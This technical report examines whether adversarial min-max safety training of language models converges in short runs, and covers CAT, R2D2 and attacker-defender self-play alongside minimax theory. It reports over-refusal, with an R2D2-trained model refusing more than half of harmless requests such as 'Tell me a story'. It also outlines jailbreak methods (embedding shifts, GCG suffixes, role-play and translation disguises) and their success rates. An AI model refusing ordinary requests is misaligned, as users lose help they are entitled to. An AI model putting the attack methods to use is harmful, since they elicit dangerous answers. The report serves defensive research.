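# Does adversarial min-max training converge when a large language model is trained for only a few passes?

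## The training problem and what convergence can mean

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model withstand deliberate attacks. Ordinary training adjusts the model until it makes few errors on the examples it is shown. Adversarial training adds an opponent that alters each example to make the model fail, then adjusts the model on the altered version. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where the opponent makes small changes to pixel values, and later applied it to large language models, where the opponent alters a request. Most of the mathematics of such contests concerns the long run, but language-model training often stops after a few hundred or a few thousand adjustments, and it is not obvious what a run of that length achieves.

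Take a chat model that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Write θ for its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and δ for the adversary's alteration of the request, chosen from some permitted set. The loss f(θ, δ) is high when the model goes along with the altered request and low when it refuses. The developer wants weights that do well against the worst permitted alteration:

min over θ of max over δ of f(θ, δ)

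The adversary's maximisation is the inner problem and the model's minimisation is the outer problem. For given weights θ, the maximum of the inner problem is the worst-case loss, Φ(θ) = max over δ of f(θ, δ), which the developer aims to make small. The developer cannot read Φ off a training log, because finding each value requires a maximisation.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained small open chat models on a problem of this kind in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Each iteration of their method, CAT, uses a batch of 64 examples, of which 56 are ordinary conversations and 8 are harmful requests. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. For each harmful request, the adversary takes ten small steps, each shifting the embeddings in a direction that makes a particular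 harmful answer more probable, while staying within a fixed radius ε of the original embeddings. The model's weights don't change during these steps. CAT then holds the shift fixed and updates the weights once to make a refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable on the shifted request, while keeping replies to ordinary conversations useful.

This loop only approximates the formula. Ten steps may not find the best δ. The adversary also aims at one chosen harmful answer, whereas in the formula it would raise the same loss that the model lowers. Xhonneux and colleagues left a closer match to future work. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) analyzes training against a limited adversary. If A(θ) is the alteration that the adversary's algorithm finds within its computing limit, the model trains to lower f(θ, A(θ)), which can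 be well below Φ(θ).

### What the adversary may choose

CAT shifts the embeddings by a bounded numerical amount, which suits gradient methods because the adversary can move a little in any direction. But no typed text produces the shifted embeddings, so the method relies on robustness to impossible inputs carrying over to real ones. The alternative is to search over text. An adversary that may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 suffixes to choose from. An earlier method, R2D2, trained against such suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 2,570 forward and backward runs of the model to attack one example with R2D2, compared with 20 for CAT.

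The adversary can also be a second language model that writes prompts. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker model a seed request and had it write two disguised versions. A defender model answered each version twice, a judge model picked the better answers and the better attack, and training then updated the weights of both the attacker and the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) alternates between the two, training each for N steps while the other stays frozen. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles, which is called self-play. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attacker of the same name, which trains against a population of defenders and can test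 drafts on a defender before submitting one.

When the attacker and defender are both language models, δ stands for the attacker's entire way of writing prompts, and the two models may no longer share a single function f. Liu and colleagues kept one score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower (their formula has the opposite signs to the one above, but the game is the same). Paulus and colleagues used objectives that are not exact opposites. An attacker rewarded for every failure of the defender can win by making it produce gibberish, so they rewarded the attacker only for tricking the defender into treating a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

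Lastly, the adversary's choice δ can be a short list of numbers. Suppose the training data fall into five groups with losses L₁ to L₅, and the adversary sets five non-negative weights that add up to one, so that f(θ, δ) = δ₁L₁(θ) + … + δ₅L₅(θ). The adversary shifts weight towards the groups on which the model does worst. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) lists learning from several data distributions as an application of this kind. A multiplier that penalizes breaking a constraint, such as a cap on harmful answers, has the same form. Because f is linear in δ, the inner problem is far easier than a search over prompts.

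### Fine-tuning, and why the runs are short

In all of these runs, a developer first pre-trains a model on a very large body of text, and adversarial training then adjusts its weights, a stage called fine-tuning. An update step is one change of the weights, and a pass, or epoch, is one sweep through the training data. CAT used 780 update steps, or five passes for most of its models.

Many projects change only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Xhonneux and colleagues used to save computation, keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction has 65,536. In such a run, θ refers only to the thin matrices, so the best available θ is the best the small correction can reach.

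When a judge grades whole answers, ordinary gradients cannot pass from the grade back through the sampled words. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Liu and colleagues subtract β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the score, where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and a fixed reference model give to the text. This penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it began. Because the attacker keeps writing new prompts, training length is better measured in update steps than in passes.

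Runs are short mainly because solving the inner problem takes so much computation. On one A100 graphics processor, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for a CAT update and 1,568 seconds for an R2D2 update, whose batch is four times as large. At that speed, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take about 36 days. Paulus and colleagues, with 16 newer processors, stopped every run at 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first. Training can also make models less useful. A model trained with R2D2 refused more than half of 40 harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", and Xhonneux and colleagues had to cap two of their loss terms because models stopped answering harmless questions when training optimized those terms too far.

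### Five meanings of "converged"

The strictest meaning is that the last iterate, the weights and the adversary as they stand when training ends, has reached a saddle point. This is a pair (θ*, δ*) at which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone:

f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ f(θ, δ*) for every θ and δ

A Nash equilibrium is the same condition stated for a game, where players may also choose at random among strategies and need not have opposed goals. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use f(x, y) = sin(x + y) to show that a saddle point may not exist. For any x, the maximiser can raise the value to 1, and for any y, the minimiser can lower it to −1, so no pair (x, y) is optimal for both. They also point out that in adversarial training the developer fixes the model before the adversary responds. This order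 makes a minimum of Φ the natural target whether or not a saddle point exists.

A weaker claim is that the averaged iterate, the mean of all the points a run has visited, approaches a saddle point. This can happen even when the run itself does not converge. With f(θ, δ) = θδ, alternating small steps of descent for θ and ascent for δ circle the saddle point at (0, 0) forever, but the mean of the points lies near it. Many of the classical guarantees concern this average, and they hold for convex-concave problems, where f is bowl-shaped in θ and dome-shaped in δ. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) note in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* that few if any guarantees are known for averages outside that setting. Averaging also takes extra computation and memory, as *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes for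 game-solving methods. Paulus and colleagues keep a moving average of both models' weights to generate steadier training data, but it favours recent steps, so it is not the average in the theorems.

Lin and colleagues use a third notion of convergence, in which the gradient of Φ is near zero. A point θ is ε-stationary when the length of that gradient is at most ε (here a tolerance, not the radius of an attack). Taking a maximum can leave kinks in Φ where no gradient exists, in which case the definition uses a smoothed version of Φ. Near a stationary point, small changes to the weights barely improve the worst case, but the worst case can still be bad. For example, with sin(x + y), Φ equals 1 at every x, so every point is stationary even though 1 is the highest value the function can take.

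In practice "converged" often means that the loss curve has gone flat. This is a fair guide when a model trains alone, because the loss is what training should reduce. Golowich and colleagues observe that min-max problems have no such single measure. The curve records f for the pair the run has reached, and it can flatten because the two sides balance, because the adversary is stuck, or because the step size has shrunk (Xhonneux and colleagues used a schedule that cuts the step size towards the end). Comparing reward curves from different judges can also mislead. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time instead of in pairs, the reward curves looked better, but the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded rose from 4.7% to 14.1%.

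The last meaning of convergence is that a new adversary gains nothing over the one from training. This can be tested by freezing the model, optimising a new adversary against it, and comparing the two adversaries' results. "Exploitability" here means Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ), the most a new adversary could gain. The term comes from game-playing research, where *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a strategy's performance against its worst-case opponent, and *ApproxED* (2023) uses it for how much players could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Because the new adversary may also fall short of the maximum, the test gives only a lower bound. The result also depends on which attacks the new adversary may use. Against one of Paulus and colleagues' defenders, their own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests and GCG, the suffix search inside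 R2D2, on 25.3%. GCG writes unreadable strings, which they had deliberately left out of training, so some of that gap reflects a wider set of attacks rather than a failure to converge.

### A flat curve over an open hole

An invented example shows how much the loss curve and exploitability can differ. Suppose the model has one weight θ and the adversary picks δ between −1 and 1. A positive δ means disguising a harmful request as role-play, and a negative δ means translating it into another language. The loss is δ(1 − θ)² when δ is positive and |δ|(1 + θ)² when it is negative, so raising θ from 0 to 1 protects against role-play but makes the model more vulnerable to translation. The worst-case loss is (1 + |θ|)², which has its minimum of 1 at θ = 0.

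Training starts at θ = 0, which happens to be the best possible weight. In each iteration, the adversary starts at δ = 0.1 and increases δ in ten steps of 0.1, stopping at 1, the strongest role-play attack. The model then takes one gradient step of size 0.1.

| Update steps | θ | Loss on the training curve | Worst-case loss Φ(θ) | Gain of a fresh adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
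| 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 2.80 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

The loss curve falls smoothly to zero and stays there, while the model's worst-case loss almost quadruples. The run has converged, but on the problem of resisting an adversary that always starts on the role-play side. An adversary that tried both sides each time would push θ back and forth around zero. The loss would first swing between 1 and 1.44, then level off at about 1.23, while θ kept jumping between roughly 0.11 and −0.11. That curve ends much higher than the one in the table, yet the model would be far safer. The game has no saddle point, because the model can always lower its loss by moving towards whichever attack it faces. It does have a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary picks each extreme at random half the time. The average loss is then 1 + θ², so the model's best reply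 is θ = 0.

### Partial convergence

In this report, partial convergence means that a run stopped while the gradient of Φ or the exploitability was still above zero by more than the measurement noise, even if the loss curve looked flat. Measurements can be coarse. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. A run can stop well short of convergence and still lower Φ substantially, so the term is not a judgment of the model's quality.

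*DACE* (2026) defines two ways that training an attacker and a defender together can fall short of convergence. In strategy collapse, the attacker concentrates on a few kinds of attack, so its choice among strategies has low entropy (little spread). In adversarial forgetting, the defender becomes, on average, more vulnerable to attacks from earlier in training.

Liu and colleagues' safety theorem shows most clearly what is lost by stopping early. It assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. The defender can then guarantee a score of at least zero by refusing everything, so the value of the game at a Nash equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer with a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, every answer is therefore safe, as far as the judge can tell. The proof depends on an attacker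 that would find a bad prompt if one existed, and a partly converged run does not provide such an attacker. Liu and colleagues concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

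## Proofs for convex-concave problems and the assumptions they need

In a min-max problem it can matter who moves first. In the invented game of role-play and translation attacks, a model that commits to its weights first can hold the loss to 1, by choosing θ = 0. If the adversary commits first, the model can bring the loss down to 0 by moving all the way towards the announced attack. Moving first is never an advantage, so for any loss

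max over δ of min over θ of f(θ, δ) ≤ min over θ of max over δ of f(θ, δ)

A saddle point can exist only when the min-max and max-min values are equal. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that they are equal for games in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. Later theorems extended this result to a wider class of problems.

### Sion's theorem

The version that most optimization papers use comes from Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958) and has three conditions. First, the permitted sets of θ and δ must both be convex, meaning that they contain the whole line between any two of their points, and compact, which for lists of numbers means bounded and including their own edges. Second, the loss f must be quasi-convex in θ, meaning that for every level c, the weights with loss at most c form a convex set. It must also be quasi-concave in δ, meaning that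 for every c, the perturbations with loss at least c form a convex set. Third, f must be lower semicontinuous in θ, so it may jump down but not up at an isolated point, and upper semicontinuous in δ, so it may jump up but not down at an isolated point. Under these conditions the two sides of the inequality are equal. Every convex function is quasi-convex and every concave function is quasi-concave, so the theorem covers all convex-concave problems that satisfy the other two conditions.

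Sion's theorem implies that a saddle point exists. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest worst-case loss, and let δ* be the attack that gives the highest loss after the model's best reply. Both exist because the sets of weights and attacks are compact. The loss f(θ*, δ*) is at least the loss under δ* after the model's best reply, and at most the worst-case loss of θ*. These two bounds are equal by Sion's theorem, so f(θ*, δ*) equals both. Therefore no other δ gives a higher loss against θ*, and no other θ gives a lower loss against δ*.

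The role-play game violates the condition on δ. Its loss is δ(1 − θ)² for positive δ and |δ|(1 + θ)² for negative δ. For any fixed θ between −1 and 1, the loss is zero at δ = 0 and rises on both sides, so it is convex in δ when it needs to be concave. The adversary can fix this by randomizing. If it plays the full role-play attack with probability p and the full translation attack otherwise, the average loss is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)(1 + θ)². This is linear in p and convex in θ, and its saddle point is the Nash equilibrium from the previous section.

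Sion showed that the two values are equal if just one of the sets is compact, but a saddle point may then not exist. For example, the loss log(1 + e^(−θ)), which is common for classifiers, falls towards zero as θ grows but never reaches it, so no best weight exists on the whole number line. Sion also built a small game that shows why the condition on jumps is needed. The maximiser picks μ and the minimiser picks ν, both between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the minimiser picks 0 when μ is below ½, or 1 when μ is ½ or more, and otherwise the loss is 1. The minimiser can always get a loss of 0 if it knows μ, but if it has to choose first, the maximiser can always make the loss 1. The game is quasi-convex, quasi-concave and compact, and the two values differ only because the loss has one jump in the wrong direction.

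### From regret to a guarantee after T steps

Sion's theorem establishes that a solution exists but gives no method for finding one. The standard method comes from online learning, the study of players who choose repeatedly without knowing what comes next. A player's regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. The signs are reversed for the maximiser.

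Gradient descent has small regret on convex losses. Suppose the permitted set has diameter D and no gradient is longer than G. The model steps by η against its gradient g_t, and if it leaves the set it moves back to the nearest permitted point. Pick any fixed θ′ to compare with. One step changes the squared distance to θ′ by at most −2η g_t·(θ_t − θ′) + η²G². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot go below zero, so adding up all the steps gives

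sum of g_t·(θ_t − θ′) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Because f is convex in θ, each term on the left is at least f(θ_t, δ_t) − f(θ′, δ_t), so the left side is at least the regret against θ′. The step size η = D/(G√T) makes the right side equal to DG√T. The argument holds however the adversary picks δ_t. Hazan (2019) stresses this point in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* because it lets the adversary choose δ_t after seeing θ_t.

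Now let both players learn in this way. To judge a pair (θ, δ), optimization papers use the duality gap:

gap(θ, δ) = max over δ′ of f(θ, δ′) − min over θ′ of f(θ′, δ)

The gap is the model's exploitability plus the amount the model could lower its loss against the current adversary. It is zero exactly when (θ, δ) is a saddle point. The worst-case loss Φ(θ) is at most gap(θ, δ) above its lowest achievable value.

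Add the two players' regrets. Each contains the total of the losses f(θ_t, δ_t) that the run actually produced, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the totals cancel. What remains is the best fixed attack's total against θ_1 to θ_T, minus the best fixed model's total against δ_1 to δ_T. Divide by T and write θ̄ and δ̄ for the averaged iterates. Convexity gives f(θ̄, δ′) ≤ the mean of f(θ_t, δ′), and concavity gives f(θ′, δ̄) ≥ the mean of f(θ′, δ_t). So

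gap(θ̄, δ̄) ≤ (regret of the model + regret of the adversary)/T ≤ 2DG/√T

*Parameter-free Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) lists the reduction as a folk theorem, and *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) proves the first inequality for a wider family of games. With D = G = 1 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 0.063. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 40,000 steps, because halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

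### Gradient steps on f = xy

The simplest test case is f(x, y) = xy, where the model picks x, the adversary picks y, and the only saddle point is (0, 0). One step of gradient descent-ascent (GDA), with both players moving at once, gives

x′ = x − ηy,  y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). The reason is geometric. The step is always at right angles to the line towards the solution, so a straight move of any length ends slightly outside the circle it started on. (When the players take turns, the adversary reacts to the model's new position, which is why the alternating version in the previous section circles instead of spiralling outwards.)

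Starting at distance 1 and running 1,000 steps gives these distances from the solution:

| Method | Step size η | Last iterate | Average of all iterates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 0.1 | 145 | 1.4 |
| GDA | 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Extragradient | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

With η = 0.1, GDA ends 145 times as far from the solution as it started, and its average is also farther away than the starting point. The regret bound does not apply here because nothing confines x and y to a bounded set. With η = 1/√1000, the run makes about five turns around the solution and drifts out to a distance of 1.65. The average depends somewhat on where on the circle the run stops, but it is always within 0.09 of the solution, and in this run it is within about 0.02.

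A longer run does not bring the last iterate closer to the solution. With the step size tuned to η = 1/√T, the last iterate's distance from the solution grows over the run by a factor of (1 + 1/T)^(T/2), which approaches √e ≈ 1.65 as T increases. The last iterate therefore ends about 1.65 times as far away as it started, whether the run takes a thousand steps or a million, while the distance of the average iterate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

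The same factor affects how well the result carries over to new data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, studied the difference between a model's worst-case loss on its training sample and its worst-case loss on the population the sample came from. For GDA with a constant step size α on a convex-concave problem, their bound on that difference grows like (1 + α²ℓ²)^(T/2), where ℓ measures how fast the gradients change. They also show that the difference itself grows exponentially for a loss of the xy type.

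### Extragradient and optimistic updates

The outward drift comes from using the gradient at the point where each step begins. If each player used the gradient at the point where the step ends, the distance would shrink by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step instead of growing by that factor. This scheme, the proximal point method, requires solving an equation at every step because the end point appears on both sides of the update.

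The extragradient method approximates the proximal point method with two gradient evaluations per step. It takes a trial step from the current point z = (x, y), computes the gradients at the trial point, and then uses them to take the real step from z. On f = xy, each step multiplies the distance to the solution (0, 0) by √(1 − η² + η⁴). With η = 0.1, about 0.7% of the starting distance remains after 1,000 steps, and the proximal point method gives the same result to three decimal places.

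Optimistic updates avoid the second gradient evaluation by predicting the next gradient. Each player assumes that the next gradient will resemble the current one and steps along 2g_t − g_{t−1}, the latest gradient plus its most recent change. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains why this works when gradients change smoothly. The error in one player's prediction depends on how far the players have just moved. If the adversary moves little, the model's prediction is good and the model moves little too, which makes the adversary's next prediction better. The errors then cancel out of the regret sum, and the gap of the averages falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

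According to Golowich and colleagues, Nemirovski proved the 1/T rate for averages in 2004, using extragradient, and showed that no method based on gradients alone can do better in general. For last iterates, Daskalakis and Panageas showed in 2018 that an optimistic method converges to a saddle point in games where each player mixes over a finite list of options, but they gave no rate. Golowich and colleagues proved that, under extra smoothness conditions, the gap of extragradient's last iterate falls like 1/√T. No method that applies the same update rule at every step can improve on this rate, and shrinking the step size over the run doesn't help extragradient either.

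The bound concerns the worst problem for a given T, and f = xy is an easy one, which is why the last extragradient iterate in the table can be a little closer to the solution than the average is. With a weaker interaction, f = 0.316xy, and the same η = 0.1, the rotation is slower and so the inward pull is weaker. After 1,000 steps the last iterate is still at 61% of its starting distance, while the average is at about 1.4%. For any number of steps, some interaction strength leaves the last iterate this far behind. This cannot happen if f is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ, with curvature everywhere above some positive minimum. In that case the last iterate converges at a geometric rate.

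### What a language model breaks

Convexity in θ fails even for a network with two weights. Suppose a detector receives u = 1 for a harmful request and u = −1 for a harmless one, multiplies u by w and then by v, and refuses when the result is positive. Let its loss be (1 − wv)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a perfect detector with zero loss. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), every request scores 0 and the loss is 1. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so this loss is not convex. It isn't quasi-convex either, so Sion's weaker condition also fails. Low-rank adaptation has the same structure, because the correction it trains is a product of two thin matrices, and flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Even a loss that was convex in the full weight matrix would not be convex in the entries of those two matrices.

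Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that training a model to be helpful subject to safety constraints is convex-concave in the probabilities the model gives to its answers, but not in its weights, which are what training changes. Without convexity and concavity, even an approximate local solution can be computationally hard to find in the worst case.

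Concavity in δ fails in two ways. An adversary that shifts embeddings searches a convex set, but the loss depends on δ through the whole network, so it can have many separate peaks, and ten small ascent steps find at most a nearby one. An adversary that writes text doesn't have a convex set, since there is no prompt halfway between two prompts. Letting the adversary randomize over attacks restores concavity in principle, as it did in the role-play game, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities. In Hazan's version of von Neumann's proof, one player spreads probability over n options while the other always plays its best reply, and the procedure comes within ε of the game's value after 2 ln n/ε² rounds, for losses between 0 and 1. With 10^90 possible suffixes and ε = 0.1, that is about 41,000 rounds, but in each one the adversary would have to update 10^90 probabilities and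 the developer would have to train the model to its optimum against the current mixture. Of the adversaries in use, those that set a few weights or multipliers come closest to satisfying concavity, because their f is linear in δ.

An adversary confined to a radius ε around the original embeddings satisfies the bounded-set assumption, but the weights of a network usually have no such limit. The gap can then be infinite. On f = xy, for example, if the average x̄ is not exactly zero, an unconstrained adversary can make x̄y as large as it likes. Golowich and colleagues measure the gap only within a ball around the solution. A developer could similarly compare the trained model only with weights within a distance D of the starting point, but that guarantee would not rule out much better weights further away. The limit G on gradients also depends on the set. In the two-weight detector, the gradient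 with respect to v is −2w(1 − wv), which grows without limit as the weights do. Farnia and Ozdaglar note that a strongly convex-strongly concave loss can't have bounded gradients on an unbounded set either, so strong curvature does not remove the need for a bounded region.

The proof needs D, G and T in advance to set the step size. Nobody knows D or G for a language model, and developers choose η by trial. T can also be uncertain if a time limit may end the run early, as in Paulus and colleagues' experiments. For a constant η, the bound on the gap is D²/(ηT) + ηG². With D = G = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.11 after 1,000 steps, and more steps never bring it below 0.1. If the step size is tuned for 1,000 steps but the run stops after 100, the bound is 0.35, compared with 0.2 for a step size tuned for 100 steps.

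The derivation also requires both players to use the same loss. Otherwise the two sums of f(θ_t, δ_t) do not cancel when the regrets are added, and the remainder can be of any size. CAT and the method of Paulus and colleagues violate this condition because their two players optimize different objectives. The players can both have low regret on their own objectives without the duality gap being small.

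After 780 updates, the bound on the averaged iterate is 0.07 if D = G = 1, but it scales with DG, which need not equal 1 for a real model. If DG were 10, the bound would be 0.72, which would rule out very little for a loss that runs from 0 to 1. Explicit constants for last iterates are worse. Golowich and colleagues bound the gap of extragradient's last iterate by 2√2·D²/(η√T), with η at most 1/(30L), where L limits how fast the gradients change. For D = L = 1, that is about 2.7 after 1,000 steps, although on f = xy the gap at the start is already no more than about 1.4. The bound needs about 720,000 steps to reach 0.1. Actual runs can do far better than their bounds, as the table shows, but then the evidence that a run has converged must come from measurement.

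### Averaging weights is not mixing strategies

Even if a training run met every other condition, the guarantee would apply to the average θ̄, while developers normally deploy the last iterate. Li and colleagues say this mismatch is why average convergence is often not enough for safety training. Their optimistic method has a last-iterate guarantee when training adjusts the answer probabilities directly. For real networks, they prove that it reaches a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on the estimation error and on how well the network can represent the ideal answers.

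A developer could deploy the average, θ̄. This works in a game with finitely many options, because each iterate is a list of probabilities. Averaging "always rock" with "always paper" gives "rock half the time, paper half the time", and the expected loss of the averaged list is exactly the average of the two losses. A network's weights are not probabilities, so averaging them can fail. With the earlier two-weight detector, a system that picks (1, 1) or (−1, −1) at random for each request never makes a mistake, but the average of the two weight vectors is (0, 0), which can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The derivation fails at the step f(θ̄, δ′) ≤ the mean of f(θ_t, δ′), because here the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

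Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and its averaging works even when the learners are not convex because it averages their outputs instead of their parameters. *Online Learning* presents boosting as a game in which one player puts more weight on the examples that are hard to classify, and the other adds classifiers that do slightly better than chance on the weighted examples. The final system keeps every classifier and takes a majority vote. If each classifier beats chance by a margin γ, the vote makes no errors on m training examples after a number of rounds proportional to ln m/γ².

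The equivalent for a language model would be to save the weights at every step and pick one saved version at random for each conversation. This makes the loss linear in the mixture again, as von Neumann's theorem requires, but it does not guarantee low regret. The proof of low regret also used convexity in θ to show that gradient steps do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice. An attacker who can retry can also exploit the random choice. If a prompt works on 10% of the saved versions, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 65% of the time.

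Developers more often use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. After each step the stored average becomes, for example, 99% of its old value plus 1% of the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last hundred or so steps. The average in the theorem counts every step equally. On f = xy, GDA with η = 1/√1000 takes about 200 steps to go around the solution once, so this EMA covers only part of a turn. It ends at a distance of about 0.5 from the solution, compared with 0.02 for the equal-weight average. The EMA's distance also stays at about 30% of the current iterate's, which keeps growing, so training for longer with the same step size makes the EMA worse.

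An EMA still damps oscillations that are fast compared with its memory, and it smooths the noise from training on small batches. It is also a single model of ordinary size that a developer can deploy. Averaging weights is less of a problem when the weights are close together, because over short distances the network's output is nearly linear in them. For example, the detectors (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9) have products wv of 1 and 0.99, and their average has a product of 0.9975, which is hardly different. So an EMA over a stretch in which the model changes little behaves much like an average of the models' outputs over that stretch. But it has no bound on the duality gap, because the proof needs the whole history and a convex loss. Golowich and colleagues cite experiments in which averaging helped to train generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to tell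 them from real ones, but they left a proof of this benefit to future work.

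## Proofs that the general non-convex problem is hard

Without convexity and concavity, it is not clear what a solution is. The function sin(x + y) from the first section has no saddle point, not even a local one. At a local saddle point, x would be at a local minimum with y fixed, and y at a local maximum with x fixed. Both slopes equal cos(x + y), so both are zero only when x + y is an odd multiple of π/2. As Jin and colleagues point out, the curvature is also the same in both directions. At each of these points, x and y are therefore either both at a local minimum, which suits only the minimiser, or both at a local maximum, which suits only the maximiser.

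*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an even simpler example, (x − y)² with x and y both between 0 and 1. The minimiser wants to match the maximiser, and the maximiser wants to be as far from the minimiser as possible, so no pair of choices satisfies both. The paper proves that deciding whether a smooth function has an approximate saddle point is NP-hard, even when the permitted error is a fixed constant. Theorists therefore look for weaker, local solutions.

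### Local solutions

Jin and colleagues define a local minimax point in a way that accounts for the order of moves. A point (x*, y*) qualifies if y* is a local maximum for the adversary and no small change in x lowers the loss after the adversary's best nearby reply. For example, (0, 0) is a local minimax point of f = −x² + 5xy − y² but not a local saddle point. If y stays at 0, moving x away from 0 lowers the loss to −x², but the adversary can reply with y = 2.5x, which raises it to 5.25x². For sin(x + y), every point with x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point, and the loss there is 1, the value the model gets when it moves first.

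The best weights may not form a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues use f = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The worst-case loss is lowest at x = 0, where y = π and y = −π are equally good for the adversary. At (0, π), the slope in x is 0.2π, about 0.63, so gradient descent moves away from the best x. If the adversary follows only the nearest local maximum, x moves to −1, where the loss is about 0.39, but the other local maximum at x = −1 gives a loss of about 1.65. The role-play game in the first section fails in the same way. Jin and colleagues also show that some smooth functions have no local minimax points. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) extends the definition to a wider class called local robust points.

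Daskalakis and colleagues use a definition that allows for error. A pair is an approximate local min-max point if neither player can improve its result by ε or more with a move of length at most s, while the other player stays put. (They write δ for s, but here δ is the adversary's choice.) Whether such points exist depends on s, on the steepest slope G, and on L, the limit on how fast the slope changes:

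- If s is below ε/G, every point qualifies, because no move that short can change the loss by ε.
- If s is below √(2ε/L), at least one such point always exists.
- If s is about as large as the whole permitted set, the condition is close to that of an ordinary saddle point, and there may be no solution.

With G = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first limit is 0.01 and the second is about 0.14. The hardness results concern the range between them, where the requirement is still quite weak. For example, in sin(x + y), a pair with x + y = π/2 qualifies even though the model's loss is at its maximum, because a move shorter than 0.1 lowers that loss by less than 0.005. Daskalakis and colleagues show that finding qualifying pairs is equivalent to finding pairs that barely change after a GDA step and a return of each player to its permitted set.

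### The class PPAD

Finding an approximate local min-max point is unusual among hard problems because a solution certainly exists. Computer scientists describe many such problems with a puzzle called End-of-a-Line. The puzzle has 2ⁿ rooms, each with at most one way in and one way out. Two short programs compute the next room and the previous one for any room. Room 0 has a way out but no way in, so it starts a line. The number of rooms is finite and no line can merge with another, so the line must end somewhere. The task is to find its end, or an end of any other line.

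Walking along the line always works, but with n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ rooms and the walk may pass through most of them. Nobody knows a general shortcut. A procedure is fast if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. PPAD is the class of search problems that a fast procedure can translate into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast procedure can translate the puzzle into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would therefore solve all of PPAD quickly, including finding Nash equilibria in finite games whose players need not have opposed goals. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

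### Joint and separate constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete. The problem stays hard even when G, L and 1/ε grow only polynomially with the number of variables, so the hardness doesn't depend on extremely steep functions or exponentially fine accuracy.

They also proved a lower bound that does not depend on any assumption about PPAD. Any algorithm that learns about f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points needs a number of queries that is exponential in at least one of 1/ε, G, L and the number of variables. By contrast, if the loss stays between −B and B, finding an approximate local minimum in plain minimisation takes a number of queries proportional to BL/ε.

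The hard examples in the 2020 result have a joint constraint, so the choices open to one player depend on what the other has chosen. Adversarial training lacks this constraint. In CAT, the training method with shifted embeddings, the adversary has the same radius ε whatever the model's weights are. The 2020 result therefore left open whether problems without a joint constraint are hard.

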